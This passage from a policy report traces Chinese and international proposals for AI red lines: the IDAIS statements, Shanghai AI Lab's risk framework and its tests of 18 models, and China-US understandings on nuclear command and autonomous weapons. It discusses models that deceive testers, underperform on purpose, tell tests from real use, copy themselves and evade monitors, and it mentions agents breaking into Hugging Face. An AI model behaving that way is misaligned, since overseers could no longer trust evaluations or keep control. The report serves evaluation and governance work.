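| Assisting weapon development | A substantial increase in people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or a violation of the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much better people do with the model than without it |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Whether the model can do it, and what the damage would be |
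| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Whether the other test results are trustworthy |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a model that can copy itself breaches the first even if it never does so. This makes testing easier, because a tester can give the model the tools, tell it to try and see whether it succeeds. It also makes the lines very strict. Security companies want AI that can attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Read literally, the statement would ban a model good enough for that work, because it could probably cause serious losses elsewhere.

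The signatories recognized that words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" do not set precise thresholds. They called for methods of testing the red lines before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules had passed an international audit.

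Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports 24 signatories. Besides Yao and Zhang, IDAIS lists Fu Ying, the former vice minister; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, also signed. Their signatures matter because companies like theirs would have to obey the red lines, but an executive's signature does not commit the company. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic.

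### From abilities to actions and triggers

The dialogue met again in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued there, says that frontier developers must demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. The signatories included Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

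The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mostly about deception. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had placed the danger largely in the future, but the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems have "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI must never do, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Yao, Xue and Fu signed again. Other Chinese signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and scientists from the Shanghai laboratory.

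The Shanghai lines apply to actions, whereas most of the Beijing lines apply to abilities. This difference may reflect how quickly models were gaining those abilities, because banning an ability has little practical meaning once many models have it. But actions are harder to test for, because a single success proves an ability, while a rare action may not appear even in a hundred runs.

Two months later, during the United Nations General Assembly, a much larger group published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December, they had not done so. The campaign's French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations. The individuals include Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng. The Chinese organisations include the Beijing Academy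 of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Zhipu, under its international name, Z.ai. Zhipu signed as a company, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

The campaign does not endorse any specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which probably helps explain its broad support. It distinguishes limits on what AI systems do from limits on how people use them, such as for social scoring. Zeng, Guan and colleagues likewise want red lines against existential risk to constrain the people and organisations behind advanced AI as well as the systems. Zeng's institute has also worked on measurement, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its suite of frontier-risk tests.

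The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, produced a more practical proposal. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. In the full text, included in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories ask governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds for cyberattack. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before deployment, and its developer might have to delay the release. They want this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they propose levels of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and early access to the riskiest systems for the relevant authorities.

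In Beijing, the same four scientists had wanted no AI to be capable of seriously damaging cyberattacks. In London, they asked developers to give vetted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, so that the defenders could fix weaknesses before wider release. Such a threshold is closer to a yellow line than a red one. It is also easier for governments to accept, because it delays a product instead of banning it. However, the signatories again left others to set the actual level.

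### The 45-degree law and the two lines

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented his "45-degree law" at the World AI Conference in 2024. He argued that safety should advance in proportion to capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a system that followed the law would move along a 45-degree line, and one whose capability advanced faster than its safety would fall below it. In 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, called the law a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

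The law is a principle rather than a measurement because the angle depends on the units. Rescaling the safety score from 0–10 to 0–100 makes the same system's slope ten times as steep. Zhou also suggested yellow and red lines, which give a developer something more definite to check. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI developed these lines in detail in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025.

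To find the lines, the drafters examine three dimensions of a risk, which they call E-T-C:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the rules that apply and the oversight available.
- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It might be a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned goal in the model.
- The enabling capability (C) is the ability that makes the harm possible. The drafters look especially for bottleneck abilities, without which the harm could not happen.

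Suppose a model can write working attacks on hospital software. On a sealed test network with trusted users, the environment and the threat source are benign. Offering the same model to anonymous customers on the open internet raises the risk, even though the capability is unchanged. The analysts start from the outcome they want to rule out, such as the shutdown of a hospital, and identify concrete scenarios that could contribute to it. They use the outcome to set the red line and the scenarios to set the yellow lines.

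Each model then falls into a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. A developer may deploy a green-zone model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on user identity checks, limits on model inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts that framework's red lines, listing specific ones for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

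### Eighteen models and eleven experiments

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the first version of the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one from France's Mistral. The laboratory could download thirteen of them and had to test the other five through their developers' services. No model crossed a red line, but the results varied widely by risk area.

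| Risk area | What the experiments measured | Verdict, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden "flag"; turning a weakness into a working attack | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most yellow |
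| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the set goal while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents defrauding people together | No zone assigned |

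The verdict on biology and chemistry is the least certain. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and would not say more without detailed threat modelling. On a six-step risk scale, it gave troubleshooting biological protocols a two and hazardous biological knowledge a three. These scores suggest that a single verdict does not suit the whole area well, because a model may know dangerous facts without being much help to someone working in a laboratory.

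The laboratory also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, though none had reached a red line. Under the 45-degree law, this is a warning, because the models were moving away from Zhou's path as their capability rose and their measured safety fell.

The choice of models and tools is encouraging for joint evaluation. A state-backed Chinese laboratory tested American and Chinese models side by side and published the results in English. For its tests of general ability, it used Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, alongside a platform called OpenCompass. Testers in both countries therefore already share at least some tools, and this did not require a diplomatic agreement.

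Results on those general tests can also depend heavily on the settings. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b can reason step by step before it answers, or reply directly. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, it scored 76.7 with reasoning and 33.3 without. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, it scored lower with reasoning (26.1) than without (33.9). If two institutes using different settings set a threshold of 50 on the mathematics test, one could report that the model had crossed it and the other that it had not. An agreed threshold would have to specify the settings, or require testers to try all of them and report the worst result.

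Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updated the work in February. This version focuses on cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It adds measures to reduce the risks and harder cyber scenarios, and it uses newly released models to repeat the test of whether one model can persuade another. The section on AI research now covers "mis-evolution", the problems that may arise when agents expand their own memory and tools.

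This change fills a gap. The Beijing line forbids a system from improving itself without human approval, but the 2025 experiment on uncontrolled research tested whether a model hid its real objective. Hidden objectives are a reasonable concern in an AI researcher, but a model could be open about its goals and still improve itself faster than people could follow. The all-green result in 2025 therefore did not show how close models were to the ability the scientists wanted to ban.

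### Cyber offence from line to verdict

Cyber offence is the area where a red line is easiest to trace to a test result. The Beijing statement rules out any system able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would cause the damage, so Shanghai AI Laboratory used two substitutes. The first is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get into a server and find a particular piece of text, the flag, and scores points for each flag it finds. The second covers more of the steps in a real attack, as the model must analyse a weakness, plan how to use it and write working code without human help.

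Both experiments scored two out of six on the laboratory's scale, and no model crossed the yellow line. These results measure ability under test conditions, and relating them to the Beijing line requires further assumptions. A flag has no monetary value, and the organisers of such exercises usually plant a weakness they know can be found. A model that solves these puzzles might fail against a large company with people watching the network, and a model might cause heavy losses without being able to solve them, by trying simple attacks on thousands of poorly protected targets.

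*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of frontier testing. In established fields, risk managers decide what level of risk is tolerable, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. This is understandable when there are few past disasters from which to estimate likelihood, but it means a yellow line for cyber offence does not correspond to any stated probability of a successful attack.

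The green verdict of July 2025 may still be right for the eighteen models, but it did not indicate what their successors could do a year later. By April 2026 the signatories in London considered some frontier systems able to find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level attack abilities within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. A joint testing programme that took a year to agree on its methods would also lag behind the newest models.

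### Copying and escaping

Self-replication looks like an even simpler red line to test, since the test is whether a working copy exists on a second machine. Shanghai AI Laboratory's demanding definition requires an agent to reproduce its own weights, application code and software environment on another machine or cluster, and the copy to function. Most of the eighteen models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone.

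Under the Beijing wording, a model that can do this without human help has already crossed a red line. The laboratory's framework would count the same ability as a warning, because it reserves red lines for unacceptable outcomes. Two institutions could therefore agree on every detail of an experiment and still disagree about whether the model had crossed a red line.

The main objection to such tests is that copying files in a prepared setting is not the same as escaping control. The testers decide where the weights are, what permissions the agent has and whether a second machine is ready to receive the copy. A model on a company's servers would have to reach weights that the company guards, find computing power that somebody else pays for, and keep running after its operators noticed. The tests cover little beyond the copying. They are still worth running, because a model that cannot copy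 itself even with these advantages is unlikely to manage without them. If the model really tried, failure is therefore stronger evidence that it cannot escape than success is that it can.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as behaviour that emerges only when a misaligned motive, an ability to do harm and evasion of monitoring occur together. A copying test measures only part of the ability to do harm. If the three conditions were independent and occurred in 10%, 50% and 20% of runs (invented figures), they would occur together in only 1%. But they are probably not independent, because a model with a motive to escape also has a motive to avoid its monitors. Multiplying separate test results could therefore badly understate the danger.

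The red line on copying is less meaningful for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so a model can be copied without stealing them, and thousands of authorised copies may be running. It would still matter whether an agent starts new copies without permission and keeps them running after someone tries to stop them.

### Thresholds for models that anyone can download

This question is pressing in China, where leading companies publish their models' weights. Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework, a companion to version 2.0, in November 2026. They start from the problem that the yellow-zone measures in version 2.0 all depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. After an open release, the developer can no longer check identities, filter requests or withdraw the model.

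Tse and colleagues want developers to test for the worst case, which is what a well-resourced group could get a model to do after further training, rather than what the released model does when asked. Safety training often does not survive further training, and the difference between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with the size of the model. A group that removes the safeguards can also publish the modified model for ordinary users to run. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a line at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

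They do not say how much lower. Instead, they add a fourth dimension, societal resilience (R), which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. It includes defences against cyberattack and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat source and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. The drafters explicitly prefer this holistic judgement to a separate test for each dimension.

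The idea is sensible, but it complicates joint evaluation. Two countries could run the same test on the same model, get the same score and reach different verdicts because one screens DNA orders and the other does not. Both verdicts would be correct under the framework. But published weights can be used outside the country whose resilience the developer assessed. A threshold that suited China or the United States might be too high for a country with weaker hospitals and fewer security engineers, so negotiators of an international agreement would have to decide which countries' resilience to base the threshold on.

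The consequences of each zone are clearer. A developer can give a green-zone model a full open release if its risk would stay acceptable even with its safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or through its own servers while it considers whether to publish. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones release. If evaluators move a model into the red zone after its weights are public, nobody can recall it, so hosting platforms and others in the wider ecosystem have to respond.

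The drafters cite the release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example. Because the model had both defensive and offensive uses, vetted security partners evaluated it first, in controlled settings. Broader access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. GLM is Z.AI's own series, so the company is presenting its own conduct as an example for others to follow. Still, a Chinese developer delayed publication for safety reasons, much as the London signatories had recommended.

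Another of their rules, more convenient for Chinese companies, scales testing to a model's "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already available. A release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. An open-weight developer that stays some way behind the American leaders would therefore avoid the heaviest requirements, however capable its models became. The drafters recognise part of this problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases and asking developers to review the thresholds periodically.

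They also leave loss of control out of their risk analysis for open-weight models, although they adopt version 2.0's red lines on it. Their reason is that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. This is defensible as a statement about evidence, and they promise to add the risk if the evidence changes. But open release removes the developer's ability to shut a model down, which would be one of the main safeguards if people lost control of it.

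### The lines that resist measurement

Power seeking is the furthest of the five Beijing lines from a usable test. None of Shanghai AI Laboratory's eleven experiments in 2025 was about it by name. It is hard to test partly because useful work often requires some power. An agent that requests more server time to finish a calculation has increased its resources, and so has one that quietly takes an administrator's password. Most people would call only the second undue, but there are many cases in between. Testers can make the line easier to test by narrowing it, for example to whether an agent ever uses permissions that nobody gave it. This would miss a system that gained influence by permitted means, such as becoming so useful that its operators stopped checking its advice.

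Researchers can in principle test the weapons line by giving people the same task with and without the model and comparing the results. The London signatories refer to controlled studies of this kind, in which frontier systems substantially improved people's virology protocols compared with internet access alone. A realistic test of the whole line would require participants to build a weapon, so evaluators test separate steps and infer the rest. They also have to choose a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, so an increase that is "substantial" for one company may be small for another.

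Deception complicates testing for every other red line because a model may underperform on purpose, as TC260's drafters also warn. Testers can catch a model that deceives clumsily, for instance one that does much worse on questions it recognises as a safety test than on equally hard questions elsewhere. If they find no deception, the model may be honest or may be good at hiding it. Tse and colleagues say that frontier models are getting better at telling tests from real use. The researchers want developers to disclose whether safety monitors read a model's full reasoning or only its final answer, which would at least help outsiders judge how far to trust a clean result.

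Testing for loss of control as a whole faces a more basic obstacle, because genuine cases become fully observable only after containment has failed, as *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* acknowledges. Evaluators therefore have to simulate the events that might lead up to one, and they have few real outcomes to check their predictions against. More realistic simulations would help, but they may also be more dangerous to run.

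Better tests would not settle where the red lines should go. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together which abilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. But Dong considers it naive to think that verification can take all the politics out of technology, and gives the placement of red lines as an example. The Beijing statement sets no red line for persuasion, for instance, while Shanghai AI Laboratory put most of its eighteen models in the yellow zone for it. Testers in China and the United States could measure how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions and agree on the result, but their governments would probably disagree about whether a given shift is dangerous manipulation or ordinary argument.

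## Military red lines: nuclear command and autonomous weapons

China and the United States have jointly stated one limit on AI in war, which is that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed on this in November 2024. Two years later, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Xi and President Donald Trump that covers military action in general, but China's official account of their meeting does not mention it. For conventional weapons, China has proposed at the United Nations a ban on autonomous weapons that have five particular features, though critics say that hardly any weapon has all five.

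### The sentence agreed in Lima

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and each government then published its own summary of the meeting. The English texts of both summaries use the same words for "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders "affirmed" this need, and *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says they "stressed" it.

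The identical wording was probably deliberate. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the readout would include the point and that the two countries had never made this statement before. Readouts usually differ because each side reports what suits it, so the match is good evidence that both governments accepted the sentence.

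The American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout has no such sentence, although Chinese diplomats used the same phrase in their *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which they submitted to the UN arms talks in Geneva. Beijing can hardly have objected to the idea, so a point's absence from a Chinese readout is only weak evidence that China rejects it.

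The Chinese readout uses the term "red lines" for four other matters that Xi said Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. The sentence on nuclear weapons comes near the end of the document, alongside praise for the two countries' dialogue on AI.

The agreement did not require either country to change its plans. Sullivan said neither government had feared that the other was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). He called human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons "a good place to start" for two nuclear powers that also lead in AI. Neither readout defines human control or provides a way to verify it. The statement is still useful because a government that later automated the decision would be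 going back on its public word, and officials can now build on wording both sides have accepted.

### What machines may still do in nuclear command

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on a system called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the analysts who interpret their signals, the plans that a leader chooses from and the links that carry an order to the forces. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, so a government could use AI in all the other parts and still comply with it.

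This could be dangerous even if a person always makes the final decision. Suppose an AI system screens sensor readings for missile launches. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless reading in 10,000. If one reading in ten million comes from a real attack, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. These figures are invented, but real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. A leader with ten minutes to respond, who knows only that the system is "99% accurate", might conclude that an attack is almost certain and start a nuclear war by mistake.

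In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed that China and the United States extend the Lima consensus. He would bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take the principle to the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. He would also add more detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risks in operation. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises his proposal.

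A ban on AI in nuclear warning and command systems would probably be impractical. Militaries have strong reasons to use software that sorts sensor data faster than people can, and the line between ordinary software and AI is hard to draw. A ban would also be nearly impossible to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect these systems. Some uses might make war less likely, such as a program that helps analysts recognise a false alarm.

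The horizontal extension, to more countries, looks easier because the Lima sentence requires so little of those who join. Russia may be the exception, since it firmly resisted rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. Even with Russia, the countries Sun names do not include India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. A false warning between India and Pakistan would give their leaders even less time to decide than one between China and the United States.

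The vertical extension would reduce the risk more, but it is harder to write. Governments could agree, for example, that no AI system may send a launch order, and that nobody may treat an AI warning as confirmed until a separate sensor of a different type supports it. They could also require officers to see the underlying data as well as the AI's conclusion. Each rule is specific enough for a military to test on its own equipment, but the other side would have to accept the results without checking them. The rules would therefore mainly help governments that already want to avoid an accident.

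Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's centre, has suggested a way to do some of this work without inspections. She warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and she recommends joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks, among other narrow forms of cooperation. In a parallel exercise, each military could respond to the same invented crisis at home and then share only how its people checked the AI system's advice. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also lists red lines in nuclear command among a few high-risk subjects for the two countries to discuss. None of these scholars speaks for the government, but their proposals show that the idea has support at more than one leading Chinese university.

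Calls for such talks have also come from outside the two countries. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the UN's arms control think tank, urged pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that an agreement on military AI was among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length. He used "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

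Bessent described the agreement in three ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

- He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would apply to a single drone choosing a single target.
- He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would leave minor actions to machines.
- He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This concerns only the start of an operation.

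If a general orders an offensive and sends out 5,000 drones that select their own targets, the order satisfies the third version, because a human launched the operation. It violates the first, because nobody is involved in the individual decisions to strike. Under the second, the answer depends on whether each strike counts as a major action or all the strikes together count as one. Bessent's remarks do not establish whether the agreement the leaders reached would permit such an offensive.

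"Involved" is just as vague. A person might choose every target, approve a machine-generated list, or monitor the system and be able to intervene. The speed of modern targeting can make approving a list almost meaningless. The American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to press investigations cited by the Guardian and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If a hundred officers shared the work, they would have six minutes per decision, enough for a real check in some cases.

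The Chinese readout is much more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The readout does not mention weapons, military decisions or military operations in connection with AI. Its summary of Trump's remarks lists super intelligence only as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. In Xinhua's readout of the leaders' talks in Washington on 24 September, Xi spoke of preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control, again with no military wording.

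Xi may have accepted a specific military limit in private that Beijing chose not to publicise. The sentence missing from the Chinese readout in Lima shows that this can happen. Or Xi may have repeated his usual formula about human control, and Bessent put it in military terms. Bot Mutiny reports that the American delegation in Geneva said that week that the two leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. This gives some support to Bessent's account, but leaders can discuss a limit without agreeing to it. The second explanation fits the Chinese text better, since Xinhua's readout uses almost the same words Xi used at the World AI Conference in July, when he was not talking about war.

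In describing the understanding, Bessent did not cite a text that both governments had approved, define "major", or mention any way to verify compliance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima understanding also lacks a way to verify compliance, but it does have a text, and its subject, the decision to use nuclear weapons, is much clearer than "major military actions".

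The two governments have opportunities to fill these gaps. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The same sentence in both countries' readouts of that meeting would be stronger evidence of an agreement than Bessent's interview.

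### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has said far more about autonomous weapons in Geneva, where governments have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In its 2022 working paper, China proposed that countries prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

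The table paraphrases the five features of an unacceptable weapon. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a weapon that lacks each feature.

| Feature | China's definition | A weapon without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | An unarmed reconnaissance drone |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone whose operator confirms each target |
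| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with a working recall command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, setting or target | A missile that attacks only radar stations |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Any weapon whose software is fixed before launch |

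China proposed that countries work towards a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, noted at the time that a weapon had to meet all five together, which set China's paper apart from other proposals that also combined a ban with regulation. One of those would have outlawed any lethal weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whereas China's would ban a weapon with no human control only if it were also unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve.

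China had put forward the same five features in 2018, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes, but used them then to define lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that lacked one of them would have fallen outside the discussion. In 2022 China at least treated such a weapon as a subject for regulation, so its position had widened somewhat even though the proposed ban had not.

### Whether the definition bans anything

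In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, argues that because China's definition requires a weapon to have all five features, the ban would exclude a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. These weapons might still be unable to tell civilians from soldiers or to judge whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. It would also be harder to hold a commander responsible for what such a weapon did. Mako adds that China kept the five-part test unchanged through the 2025 talks.

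A traditional landmine has four of the five features in China's definition: it is lethal, no human controls it once it is laid, nobody can switch it off remotely, and it explodes under whoever steps on it. It falls outside the definition only because it does not learn. China would probably call a mine automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it asks other countries to respect in its paper. But a drone that chooses its own human targets, cannot be recalled and runs on fixed software would also fall outside the definition. A manufacturer could also take almost any weapon out of the banned category by adding an off switch.

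Together, these features also make a weapon less useful. Few commanders would want one that attacks regardless of target, cannot be stopped and develops in ways they do not expect, because it could attack their own troops. The ban would therefore mostly cover weapons that armies already have good reason to avoid.

A reply can be drawn from China's paper, which argues that a weapon's "killing chain" runs from observation through decision to action, and that autonomy in some of these steps need not lead to indiscriminate killing. A general ban could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences. The paper's model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but not other military uses of lasers. That protocol is a fair precedent for a narrow ban that is still worth having. The paper also says that the basic features include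 but are "not limited to" the five, which in effect leaves the list open, and it asks for more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution.

The proposal also sets conditions for acceptable weapons. They must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Read literally, these conditions would exclude many guided missiles, which cannot be called back once fired, and drones that continue to their targets after the enemy has jammed their radio links. But neither kind of weapon has all five features that would make it unacceptable.

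This leaves a large gap between the two categories. The unstoppable drone with fixed software falls into it, and the paper does not explain how countries should treat such a weapon. On a strict reading they may not use it because it is not acceptable, while on a lenient reading they may because it is not prohibited. The paper's enforcement provisions favour the lenient reading, since they let each country choose its own measures according to its national situation. China proposed putting only the ban on weapons with all five features into a binding international instrument.

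The criticism is therefore correct about the ban but leaves out part of China's position. China has endorsed demanding standards for the weapons it would allow, but it would let each army judge its own compliance. Under the main treaty on the subject, all countries that develop new weapons are supposed to review whether those weapons are lawful. Mako finds that Beijing reveals very little about its reviews, and says much the same of other major powers.

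The definition also makes the broadest version of Bessent's account of Shenzhen harder to accept. In that version, Xi agreed that humans must be involved in every military decision that AI makes, which goes well beyond what his diplomats have proposed in Geneva. The narrower version, which covers only launching major operations, would be compatible with China's paper and would not require Beijing to give up any weapon.

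The impossibility of termination is the most promising feature for joint testing. A military can check whether an operator's stop command reaches a weapon and whether the weapon then stops, much as a laboratory checks whether a model shuts down when told to. In its paper, China also supports exchanges between countries through case studies and scenario workshops on reducing risk. Governments could start by discussing stop commands in such a workshop, without revealing how their weapons find targets. They would learn how other militaries design and test these commands, though not whether a particular weapon works as described.

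### Where China stood in Geneva

China has long favoured a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in principle. In a 2024 statement quoted by Mako, it supported one "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. Chinese diplomats repeated this condition at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. The following month, 156 countries at the Assembly backed a resolution urging the CCW talks to complete the elements of an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

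China also wants the work to stay in the CCW. In a working paper for the treaty's members, China (2025) called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing these weapons and asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. A good argument for China's preference is that the military powers belong to the CCW, and rules they rejected would achieve little. But keeping the work there also lets China support a treaty with little risk that one will soon restrict its forces.

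The treaty's members began meeting on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. Objections from Russia and the United States then weakened the text in stages. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were still in the draft at about 2 a.m. on the last morning, but both were gone by 3:30. Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

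Observers described this result differently. The Guardian's report called it a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, while the headline of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described an agreement to keep talking without a firm commitment. Governments agreed to develop something, but the final wording no longer requires it to prohibit any weapon. This was also a loss for China's own 2022 proposal to ban some weapons and restrict others.

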